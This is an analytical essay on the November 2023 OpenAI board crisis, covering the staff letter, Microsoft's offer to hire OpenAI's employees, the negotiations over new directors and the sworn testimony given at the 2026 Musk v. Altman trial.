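Shear confirmed his appointment as OpenAI's chief executive at about 1 a.m. on Monday. Silicon UK's *Altman, Brockman Join Microsoft After Shock OpenAI Ouster* puts this about an hour after Nadella's announcement, in which Nadella had already welcomed him by name. Within hours of taking the job, Shear publicly promised an independent investigation into the process around the dismissal, which he said had been "handled very badly" and had "seriously damaged our trust".

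On Tuesday, explaining his return to OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening" because it was the best path for him and the team. He still kept negotiating with the board on Monday and Tuesday, with Microsoft's help.

### Monday 20 November: the staff letter

Employees began circulating an open letter to the board on Monday. They accused the directors of undermining the company and wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that OpenAI's leaders had worked with the board around the clock to find a solution, but the directors then replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

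In the copy that Money Central reprinted, the employees demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The employees called the directors incompetent but could not remove them, so they needed the directors to choose their own successors.

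The threat was slightly ambiguous. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. Signing committed nobody to a date and was much easier than resigning. But the employees had named an employer and told the board that Microsoft had assured them "there are positions for all OpenAI employees at this new subsidiary" (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

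That went well beyond Nadella's Sunday night post, which had mentioned only Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues. Within hours, the staff believed that Microsoft would take everyone, presumably because somebody there had told them so in private. The promise was also well timed, because it meant an ordinary engineer could sign without fearing unemployment. An offer to only a few famous researchers would have left the rest wondering what would happen to them if OpenAI collapsed.

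Press reports gave very different numbers of signatures, mainly because people kept signing throughout the day. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted an early count of 505 out of 700 employees, which Tech Monitor reproduced. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* used a similar figure and noted the story was still developing. Later reports gave about 650, then more than 700, and finally 745 or 747. The reports also gave different staff totals. Swisher's 505 is 72 per cent of 700 employees, but 66 per cent of the 770 that most other reports used. At 747 of 770, about 97 per cent of the staff had signed.

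The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), obtained a copy of the letter and found that the signatures amounted to a majority of the 770 employees, but could not confirm that all of them came from OpenAI staff. A few doubtful signatures would hardly matter, because even the earliest count, if roughly right, meant that the board could lose most of the company's employees.

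Gulf News reported that both Murati and Sutskever signed the letter. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, wrote on X that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do all he could to reunite the company. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four seats, so they had a majority without him. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and none of the other three could credibly claim to speak for its researchers.

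According to the letter's signatories, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees offered this as proof that the board was unfit. The position was legally defensible, given the directors' duty to the charity's purpose. It also had some value in a negotiation. If the directors really didn't mind losing the company, neither the staff nor Microsoft could frighten them by threatening to cause its collapse.

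But the directors would have had to mean it, and the staff would have had to believe them. The directors had spent the weekend discussing their own resignations, which suggests they cared a good deal about keeping OpenAI together. By Monday, letting OpenAI collapse would no longer have stopped Altman's work, because he and most of the researchers could have continued it at Microsoft, outside the control of any charity's board. Toner later testified that the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us", California Insider reported.

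Nadella gave several interviews on Monday. He told Swisher that Microsoft's customers had nothing to worry about even if OpenAI disappeared, since Microsoft had the rights, the people and the compute to continue the work itself. Microsoft already owned the compute, and its licence gave it broad rights to the existing technology. But most of the people who knew how to build OpenAI's next model still worked at OpenAI. Nadella also told interviewers that he was open to Altman working at either company, and that OpenAI's governance had to change.

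Scott then publicly promised OpenAI's staff that anyone who needed a job at Microsoft would have one at matching pay. This addressed a financial risk to employees that compute could not. Many were expecting to sell shares in a tender offer, an arranged sale to outside investors, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they stood to lose that money if the company fell apart.

Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce, also tried to recruit OpenAI's employees, offering to match their full pay and asking them to email him their CVs. Fortune (2023) reported his offer alongside Microsoft's and concluded that Nadella's "blanket job guarantee" had forced the board to act. Salesforce sold business software and had nothing comparable to Azure for training the next GPT. But Benioff also wasn't offering to keep the team together under Altman, as Microsoft was, so comparing the two offers gives only a rough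 idea of how much compute added to the appeal of Microsoft's.

### Tuesday 21 November: choosing the directors

On Tuesday morning Altman messaged Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". Nadella asked whether its members would be Larry Summers (an economist and former US Treasury secretary), another person and "you three", and added, "Is that still the plan?" The word "still" suggests that they had discussed the board before, and "you three" suggests that Altman expected to have a seat on it.

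Altman then asked whether one candidate would be acceptable to Microsoft, and Nadella answered "No". The names were blacked out when the messages first became public. Lawyers introduced a fuller version during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire reported many of the names. Scott had given his "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections with Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

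These were commercial objections. A director with loyalties to Google or Amazon might have encouraged OpenAI to look for another cloud provider, or learned about plans Microsoft wanted to keep private. An investor would worry about that, but a charity with a duty to the public might have seen some advantage in a director who understood Microsoft's competitors, particularly when OpenAI depended so heavily on one supplier.

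Nadella, Scott and Smith, who joined the thread to help, proposed plenty of people they did like. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, whom he called "solid, thoughtful, calm", and Leslie Kilgore, both of whom had links to Netflix. Scott noted with approval that Kilgore was also a director of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owned. He added half a dozen others, including LinkedIn's former chief executive, Jeff Weiner. He also offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he said he wasn't really serious, and Nadella gave that message a thumbs down.

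Musk's lawyer later asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". A business partner could reasonably want that, but the board's job under its charter was much broader than keeping the company intact.

By evening Altman was proposing a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive without a seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into Altman's dismissal. Smith objected that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom he described as smart "but so mercurial", and called the proposal too risky. Altman didn't like it either, but wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the others could "live with it". Nadella asked if he could call Summers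 that night, and Altman sent him the number.

(GeekWire puts Altman's message thanking the group at 2:38 p.m., which is hard to square with its statement that the framework emerged by evening. The order of the messages is clearer than the exact times.)

GeekWire describes Microsoft's role in the thread as "closer to a shadow veto". This roughly fits Greene and Gordon, neither of whom joined the board, although the messages alone don't prove that Microsoft's objections were the reason. It is too strong for Summers, who became a director despite Smith's complaint. Microsoft's executives had not suggested any of the three final directors in the thread, though Desmond-Hellmann, whom they had suggested, joined the board the following March. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points seem true, but the board was negotiating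 with Altman, who was asking Microsoft which directors it could accept, so Microsoft could influence the result without making a demand of the board.

It was also odd that Altman was helping to choose his own supervisors. The directors had dismissed him because they felt unable to oversee him, and he was now discussing their replacements with OpenAI's largest investor, though the old directors still had to agree to any replacement.

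### The settlement

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that it had reached an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Taylor became chair of the new board, Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat. Altman also agreed to the investigation into his conduct.

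The board gave way on the main point, who ran OpenAI, but did not meet all of the employees' other demands. They had wanted every director to resign and Taylor and Hurd to be appointed, but D'Angelo remained and Summers joined Taylor instead of Hurd. Altman had to accept an investigation and a board without him on it, after insisting repeatedly that everyone who had supported his removal should go.

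The directors could win these concessions because nobody outside the board could legally replace them. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, and the staff could threaten to leave, but Altman could return to OpenAI only if the directors agreed. He evidently wanted to return enough to accept terms he disliked, including Summers and an investigation, when he could have led a laboratory inside Microsoft instead.

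Microsoft, too, preferred this result to hiring OpenAI's staff, and it never found out whether hundreds of them would really have come. Nadella wrote that evening that he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board" and called them a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Altman said in a statement that he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support".

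### Whether Microsoft threatened OpenAI's compute

No press report, text message or testimony has surfaced in which Microsoft threatens to cut off OpenAI's compute. In public posts on both Friday and Sunday, Nadella committed Microsoft to the partnership, and OpenAI's services kept running throughout. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella denied under oath having demanded Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

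The idea of such a threat came largely from the investors' plan that Forbes reported on Saturday. In the passage that Slashdot reproduced, a single source described the "withheld cloud computing credits" as part of a playbook, and Forbes said it was unclear whether the companies could exert enough pressure to make it work. Summarising the story the same day, Oreskovic cited multiple sources and wrote that investors were teaming up with Microsoft to threaten "withholding of computing resources", which sounds considerably worse than a delay in credits. On Sunday Kahn wrote, as his own analysis, that Nadella "could threaten" to cut off OpenAI's access to computing power. A reader following the news that weekend could easily have concluded that Microsoft had threatened to switch off the servers.

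Duhigg's account is stronger evidence that Microsoft considered applying pressure, because it describes what the company's own executives were planning. They were ready to use the money Microsoft had not yet handed over as leverage to get Altman back. Delaying it could have deprived OpenAI of future computing capacity as well as cash. But Duhigg describes a fallback plan, which does not show that Microsoft told the directors the money would stop.

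Kahn wrote that some investment firms were threatening to pull out of the tender offer, which would have stopped employees from selling their shares at the $86 billion valuation. This gave employees a reason to turn against the board that didn't involve compute. Some investors also considered suing, although Fortune (2023) pointed out that those who had bought in through an earlier share sale in April had few options and no control over the company.

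The written record is incomplete because Nadella and Altman used several of their texts to arrange phone calls, and Nadella also spoke to board members during the crisis. Courthouse News reported his testimony that he could not get clear answers from them about their decision. There is no public recording of what he told them, and the directors would have understood any remark about OpenAI's dependence on Azure even if he had not phrased it as an explicit threat.

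## What Microsoft and OpenAI would each have had if the staff had left

Microsoft never had to carry out its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. To train a successor to GPT-4 at Microsoft, Altman would have needed enough of his researchers to follow him, chips, and OpenAI's existing models and code. He would also have needed courts and regulators to leave the new team alone.

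### The $25 billion bill

Microsoft's estimate of roughly $25 billion was for matching the employees' pay and their unvested equity, which means shares that OpenAI had granted them but that they had not yet worked long enough to keep. Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition, according to GeekWire. Spread over 770 employees, it comes to about $32 million each. It is about 29 per cent of the $86 billion valuation in the tender offer, and nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. (The higher figure of $29 billion, which also came up at the trial, works out at about $38 million each and a third of the valuation.)

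An average of $32 million per employee is surprisingly high. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* cites a Business Insider report that base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000 and came with equity worth $2 million over four years. That totals $3.2 million over four years, a tenth of the average. Patel and Nishball expected employees who had been there several years to get packages of $10 million or more, but even $10 million for every employee would have cost only $7.7 billion.

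Nearly all of the $25 billion must have been for equity, because paying 770 people $300,000 each would cost $231 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the total. Perhaps a few senior people held very large stakes, or Microsoft valued old grants at the new, much higher share price. The sum may also have included rewards for future work. No public breakdown exists, and the number of people it covered is uncertain. The American Bazaar, reporting Nadella's testimony in May 2026, describes it as the cost of Altman, his leadership team and "many" employees, which may mean fewer than 770.

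Microsoft was prepared to pay $25 billion for OpenAI's staff, without ChatGPT's brand or its users. It could afford this. The sum was around 12 per cent of its 2023 revenue of about $212 billion, and Patel and Nishball expected it to pay in its own shares over several years. But the hires would not have been the bargain that Semafor described on the Monday after the firing, when it concluded that Microsoft had most likely just acquired an $80 billion company "for basically nothing".

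### Whether the staff would have come

Many who signed the letter did not want to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee, still in touch with the staff, who called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee described Microsoft as "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. Others said they had left large corporations so they could work quickly.

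Money was another reason to stay. Fortune (2023) reported that the tender offer was due to end in early December and that the buyers had not yet wired any money. It judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned to OpenAI. Staff who moved to Microsoft would therefore have given up a sale only weeks away.

Microsoft had promised to match the staff's pay, but according to Sohail the promise was only verbal, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would pay for the equity they lost. The doubt was reasonable, because a tender offer normally lets staff sell shares they have already earned, whereas GeekWire describes the $25 billion as covering unvested shares. It is unclear whether Microsoft also meant to replace the earned shares.

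The offer was also unpopular inside Microsoft. The company had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries, and hundreds of its employees were reportedly furious that it would match OpenAI's pay for staff who joined from there. Managers would have had to have the two groups work together, perhaps on the same projects.

All this evidence of reluctance comes from one Business Insider report, which Sohail and DailyAI both summarise. Its sources were anonymous, and they spoke after the crisis had ended well for them, when they could safely say they had never meant to leave. Still, their complaints are specific, and people who stood to lose a large payout by leaving had an obvious reason to hope they wouldn't have to. Some staff also felt pressure to sign, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many would have left.

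Staff may have been serious about leaving OpenAI even if their threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. According to DailyAI, insiders said that staff were ready to leave but would have looked for jobs at other AI start-ups. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in InformationWeek's *Weekend OpenAI Drama Ends with Huge Microsoft Power Play*, expected Amazon, Google and Facebook to try to hire them as well. If he was right, a researcher who disliked Microsoft could still have resigned and gone on working with large numbers of chips.

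Where the researchers went made little difference to the board, because OpenAI would have lost them anyway. A job at Microsoft made resigning safer as long as it was better than unemployment while people looked for something they preferred. The directors could not tell how many of the signatories were bluffing, and Toner later testified that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat, California Insider reported.

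Where the staff went mattered a great deal to Microsoft. If they had gone to different companies, Microsoft would have lost its main supplier of AI models and gained only part of the team that built them. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them "was definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join Microsoft's competitors. Courthouse News reported that he gave a similar account at the trial, naming Google and Musk's company xAI among the places he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining.

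Microsoft did not need all 770 people, because it already had salespeople, lawyers and engineers who ran OpenAI's models on Azure. Patel and Nishball expected "hundreds of technical staff" to move. A few hundred who knew how to train a large model, with Altman and Brockman to keep them together, might well have been enough.

### Chips for a second laboratory

Patel and Nishball also published the most detailed public estimates of the chips Microsoft could have given the new team. They wrote that Microsoft was directly buying more than 400,000 GPUs in 2024 for training and running models, and renting tens of thousands more from Oracle and from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda. The Arizona site planned for OpenAI was to have more than 75,000 GPUs by mid-2024, less than a fifth of those direct purchases.

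These were outside estimates from a specialist newsletter, which cited "our data" without explaining where it came from. The total also overstates how many GPUs would have been available to the new team. Microsoft needed many of the 400,000 to run Copilot and to serve customers who used OpenAI's models through Azure, and GPUs that arrived in December 2024 would not have helped a team when it started work in January of that year.

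If the estimates were roughly right, the new team could have begun training at the largest scale around the middle of 2024, about seven months after the move. Until then it could have run experiments on smaller groups of chips, which researchers need to do anyway before an expensive training run. Patel and Nishball thought a start-up would have lost more than a year. They wrote that it would have had "tremendous difficulty" getting enough compute to build a model on the scale of GPT-5 before Anthropic or Google did.

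Microsoft had a legal problem because the Arizona machines were meant for OpenAI. Its 2023 contract required it to deliver a series of supercomputers to OpenAI, though the CMA redacted their size and delivery dates. Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to order more chips to both honour the contract and supply the new team. Those chips would have taken time to arrive because of the shortage.

OpenAI's own supply of compute was tight even without a second laboratory to share it with. Its demand grew so quickly that by 2024 the two companies had to sign additional compute agreements, according to the CMA. But much of that demand came from OpenAI's researchers, and it would have fallen if they had left. With hardly anybody to run a large training job, OpenAI would have had less use for a new supercomputer and good reason to return it to Microsoft, probably in exchange for money or looser contract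 terms. It would still have needed the chips that ran ChatGPT for as long as it had customers.

### The models and the code

Starting from GPT-4 would have saved the new team a lot of time. According to Patel and Nishball, Microsoft had full legal rights and access to the weights of the base GPT-4 model, its fine-tuned versions and the image generator DALL-E 3. They read Nadella's mild statement on the Friday evening as a thinly veiled threat to the new leadership that Microsoft could do without OpenAI.

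To build the next model, the team would also have wanted OpenAI's training data and code. The weights don't show which text OpenAI had selected, how it had cleaned it, or which training methods had failed. Patel and Nishball noted that all of this was stored on Azure, but did not know whether Microsoft had the legal right to use it. They thought Altman's team could have continued almost where it had left off if it had the data and code. Otherwise, they estimated a delay of only four to six months, because the researchers would have remembered much of their work.

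The published terms of Microsoft's licence do not show whether Microsoft could have used OpenAI's code to build a competitor to OpenAI. OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA also mentions "several restrictions" on how either company could commercialise the technology, and it redacted most of them. One of the redacted sentences begins "Any use of OpenAI's IP". That sentence may have set a minor condition, or it may have prohibited Microsoft from building a competitor with the code.

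OpenAI could have sued over trade secrets. Microsoft's engineers had learned a great deal about OpenAI's models by helping to run them, but Semafor thought a case against Microsoft would be hard to win because so much AI technology is open source. It also noted that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and argued that OpenAI could hardly claim to have lost money after dismissing Altman for commercialising the technology too quickly. This last argument is weak because the board had never given that reason for dismissing him, and a company that sues over trade secrets can ask a court to stop their use as well as to award damages.

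A lawsuit might therefore have slowed the new team even if OpenAI had eventually lost. Microsoft's lawyers would probably have kept the team away from OpenAI's training code until they were sure of the licence. The four to six months would then have run at the same time as the wait for the Arizona site, so the team might have lost little time.

### Inflection as a test of the law

In 2023 nobody had tested whether a company could hire nearly all the staff of an AI lab without going through a merger review. Microsoft did something very similar four months later. In March 2024 it hired almost everyone at Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. (The third co-founder was Reid Hoffman, the Microsoft director who had left OpenAI's board a year earlier.)

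When the British regulator investigated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, Microsoft argued that this was ordinary recruitment. It said that each employee had chosen individually to resign, that its offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and that Inflection still owned its products and intellectual property. Microsoft therefore claimed to have acquired only "bare assets", of the kind a company could get by recruiting staff and buying equipment separately on the open market.

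The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument. British merger law applies to an "enterprise", which it defines as all or part of a business's activities. The test was whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by assembling the same people and assets one at a time. The CMA decided it had, because the team arrived with its shared know-how, projects and ways of working, and carried on developing consumer AI inside Microsoft. Microsoft had also acquired access to Inflection's computing clusters, but the CMA said its finding did not depend on them, since the core team and its know-how would have been enough for a merger.

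The same reasoning would fit OpenAI's staff even better. They had threatened in a joint letter to move together, under the same chief executive, to a subsidiary that Microsoft had designed for them. Microsoft would have had difficulty presenting that as several hundred separate career decisions. Its existing relationship with OpenAI probably wouldn't have kept the move from counting as a merger either, since British law also treats a shift from influence over a company to control of it as a merger. The CMA opened an inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023 even though the staff had stayed.

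The CMA treated the Inflection hire as a merger but cleared it, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British chatbot use and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. OpenAI would have been a more difficult case. It had the most popular chatbot, and the CMA was already worried that Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models. If the researchers had moved, Microsoft would have decided who could buy whatever they built next.

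But a review would have come too late to help the board. Microsoft announced the Inflection deal on 19 March 2024, and the CMA began its formal investigation in July and decided on 4 September, when Inflection's staff had been at Microsoft for more than five months. A regulator might have put conditions on Microsoft, but it could not have made researchers return to OpenAI. When Semafor said in 2023 that even the head of the FTC could do little about the move, it was too confident about the law but perhaps about right for the following few months.

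An important difference from OpenAI is that Inflection had agreed to the deal. Microsoft paid Inflection for a licence to its technology, so that the new employees could use what they knew without being sued. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. In November 2023 Microsoft already had a licence from OpenAI, though perhaps not a broad enough one. However, OpenAI's directors had not waived any claims over the hiring of its staff. They could have asked for a high price to do so, which was one of the few ways the board could still have caused Microsoft trouble after the staff left.

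### The OpenAI left behind

If everyone who signed the letter had left, about 23 of OpenAI's 770 employees would have remained. They would still have had ChatGPT, its users and brand, the right to use and sell GPT-4, and a contract requiring Microsoft to keep providing computers. Nothing would have failed on the first day. OpenAI was earning about $80 million a month, while a rough estimate from April 2023 implied that ChatGPT cost about $21 million a month to run. That estimate was old and left out the cost of serving business customers, but it suggests that OpenAI could have paid for its servers for a while, though it would still have needed staff to maintain them.

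If its researchers had left, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft money under long-term contracts for supercomputers designed to train models it could no longer develop. The exclusive-cloud clause would still have kept it from moving to another large provider.

OpenAI's credits from Microsoft may also have been less useful without its staff. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's finances who told TechCrunch that the credits covered most of OpenAI's training costs, while OpenAI paid for inference largely in cash. This describes a later period, and the split may have been different in 2023. If it was similar, OpenAI would have had plenty of credits for training it could no longer do, and would have needed cash to keep ChatGPT online.

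New investors were unlikely to provide the money. Semafor pointed out that OpenAI would need billions of dollars more, and that its board had just acted against the interests of all its existing investors. Some customers were reportedly considering a move to Anthropic, Google or the language-model developer Cohere even before anyone had left. Patel and Nishball also thought that OpenAI's project to design its own chips, which might one day have made it less dependent on others, was "effectively dead" without Altman and a few colleagues.

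Inflection gives some idea of what happens to a lab after its staff leave. It appointed a new chief executive and turned from consumers to business customers. Some of its former employees, by then at Microsoft, had to help their replacements run the technology for a time. In August 2024 Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its GPUs, and let them export their conversations. The CMA observed that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing it. OpenAI had a far stronger product than Pi, so its decline might have taken longer. But its directors could not have counted on Microsoft's money or cooperation, both of which Inflection had.

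### What an employer without chips could offer

Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Benioff's offer of jobs at Salesforce covered equity as well as cash. He could probably have kept that promise for a few dozen people, but $25 billion for everyone would have been a lot for a company much smaller than Microsoft. Salesforce might have had less trouble with competition regulators than Microsoft, because it had no chatbot comparable to ChatGPT and no existing influence over OpenAI.

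Salesforce could not have given the researchers tens of thousands of GPUs by the middle of 2024. It would have had to rent them from a company like Microsoft or Google during a shortage. It also had neither GPT-4's weights nor any right to use OpenAI's code. The researchers would have kept their salaries but lost a year or more of progress, much as they would have at a start-up.

Google and Amazon had the chips but no licence to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's researchers could have worked at a large scale there, but they would have had to leave GPT-4 behind and either join an existing team or start again. Only Microsoft had both the chips and the licence, so its offer was strong partly because of its contract with OpenAI, not just its data centres.

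## Why the board gave way: the evidence up to the 2026 trial

The directors and Microsoft's executives have explained their motives mostly in sworn testimony for Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit about a different dispute. Musk filed it in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped found. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he sued for breach of charitable trust (roughly, misusing money that donors gave for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

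### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk's lawyers brought up the events of November 2023 to argue that Microsoft had great influence over the charity's board without any formal role in it, GeekWire reported. At Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025, his lawyer tried to limit questions about those events, objecting that the board's process had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's lawyer replied that a magistrate judge had already ruled the events relevant. The exchange appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy of the testimony posted on an internet forum.

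Nearly everyone involved had a reason to tell the story their own way. Musk's side needed Microsoft to look powerful. Microsoft preferred to seem uninvolved, and its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses "And Microsoft wasn't there?", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who blogged from the courtroom for The Verge. OpenAI had to defend its position that the charity's board governs the company. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had to defend their decision to fire Altman.

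On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explained that the jury was only advising the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023.

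International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before those dates. The board crisis came after them, so the jurors did not have to decide what Microsoft did that weekend or whether it was wrong. The testimony was sworn, and opposing lawyers tested much of it, but no court has made findings about Microsoft's role.

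Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It is unclear whether he has done so. His company xAI took a case against OpenAI to the same court that summer, but International Business Times describes it as a separate dispute about data-centre trade secrets. An appeal in the charity case would have to address the deadline before the court could consider Microsoft's conduct.

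### Toner, Sutskever and Murati

Toner gave the most direct evidence that Microsoft's job offer mattered. She testified that it had "changed the calculus" of how best to pursue the charity's mission, Luciano-Adams reported. She thought the offer made the staff's threats to leave more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement".

Her account flatters the board in one way, since losing to one of the world's largest companies is less embarrassing than misjudging your own staff. But it fits the order of events quite well, and she had to answer hostile questions about her own conduct. However, she speaks for only one of the four directors. The notes by Field and Lopatto (2026) on McCauley's deposition cover Altman's honesty and a "culture of deceit" at OpenAI, but not why McCauley gave way.

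Sutskever testified at the trial that he changed his position because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. He called supporting Altman's return "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra. He blamed the firing for the danger and, in that report, did not blame Microsoft. But by the time he signed the staff letter on Monday, employees were threatening to go to Microsoft, so he could hardly have thought about OpenAI's collapse without thinking about Microsoft's job offer.

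Sutskever's deposition also describes a meeting between the board and OpenAI's executives after the firing. The executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered to the effect that it would be consistent, though Sutskever remembered her putting it more directly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his own answer was "definitely" no. The four directors therefore did not agree on how bad it would be to lose the company, and the same threat might have frightened only some of them.

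Musk's lawyer also asked Sutskever why the board as a whole had resigned and reinstated Altman. The public copy of the deposition leaves out his answer, which is a pity, because he was in a better position to know than almost anyone. (He was not a disinterested witness either. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.)

Murati testified by video that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" when the board fired Altman. She wanted him back and said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues. Her private messages better show how things looked at the time. When Altman asked her during the crisis whether events were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reported. She also told him that the board would replace him with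 a "rando Twitch guy", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

That was Shear, whom the directors chose on Sunday, so the messages were probably sent that day. If so, someone in close contact with both sides thought Altman was losing just hours before Microsoft announced its offer.

### Nadella, Altman and the new directors

Nadella said he made the offer because OpenAI's employees were going to leave anyway. He testified that he did not want Altman and Brockman to start a separate company, or recruiters to hire away the staff one by one. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He was describing an attempt to protect Microsoft's supply of AI models. This is believable because Microsoft had a great deal to lose if the researchers scattered.

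Nadella also said that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". This is harder to accept, because a promise of a job for everyone who leaves makes employees less dependent on their employer. The board had less control over them on Monday than on Sunday. Nadella may have wanted to calm things down, but that would not contradict Toner's testimony, which is about the offer's effect on the board.

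His neutrality about Altman is also open to doubt. He denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement, and no public message contains such a demand. But The American Bazaar paraphrases him as testifying that he needed to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return. Although this is a small outlet's paraphrase, it fits the texts he exchanged with Altman on Tuesday about possible directors, and he could have helped Altman return without demanding it of the board.

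According to Rallies' *Altman Testifies on Musk Lawsuit, Reveals 2023 Ouster and Microsoft Temptation*, Altman testified that he had seriously considered going to Microsoft. That page puts the firing in May 2023 instead of November, so it is weak evidence by itself. Altman's own post from November 2023 is better evidence, because in it he said he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft. If he meant it, the researchers who threatened to follow him would have been joining him there.

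The lawyers argued at length about who chose the new board. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed vetting and approving the charity's new directors, which meant a profit-making company was "essentially choosing" them. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reported that another of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, presented texts between Altman, Nadella and Taylor to question whether the charity's board can really appoint and fire executives. Taylor answered that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Toner agreed that the board technically had a say.

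Taylor is right about the law, and Toberoff has a point about the practice. But Toberoff overstates it, because Microsoft had not suggested any of the three final directors in the texts. The texts about candidates date from Tuesday, when the directors were already negotiating their departure, so Microsoft's objections affected the terms on which the board gave way but can't explain why the board was willing to negotiate.

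### Which threats came before the offer

Reporters covering the trial explained Altman's return differently. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he returned "after employees protested". Piedmont Exedra says he and Brockman returned after Microsoft announced that it was offering all the employees jobs. Both events did precede his return, and the order of events over the weekend helps to distinguish the two explanations.

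Brockman, Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor resigned on Friday, before Nadella texted Altman about his idea. On Saturday afternoon the board let pass a deadline that was supposed to avert a mass resignation, more than three hours before Altman received the details of the proposed Microsoft subsidiary and more than a day before Nadella announced any jobs. By Sunday morning Microsoft's executives believed the threat. Internal Tech Emails (2026) has the opening of an email about the firing that Scott sent to Nadella, Smith and others at 7:31 a.m. that day, which appears to be the email where he mentioned a "whole horde" of employees ready to resign. Nadella announced the jobs in a public post about 16 hours later.

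So Microsoft did not start the revolt, but the early threats had not made the board give way. The directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, then changed their minds, and on Sunday they hired Shear. They gave way on Tuesday. Between Sunday night and Tuesday, more than 700 employees signed a written threat to leave for Microsoft, which promised to match their pay. This threat came after Microsoft's offer and was much more serious for the board than the earlier reports that many employees were upset.

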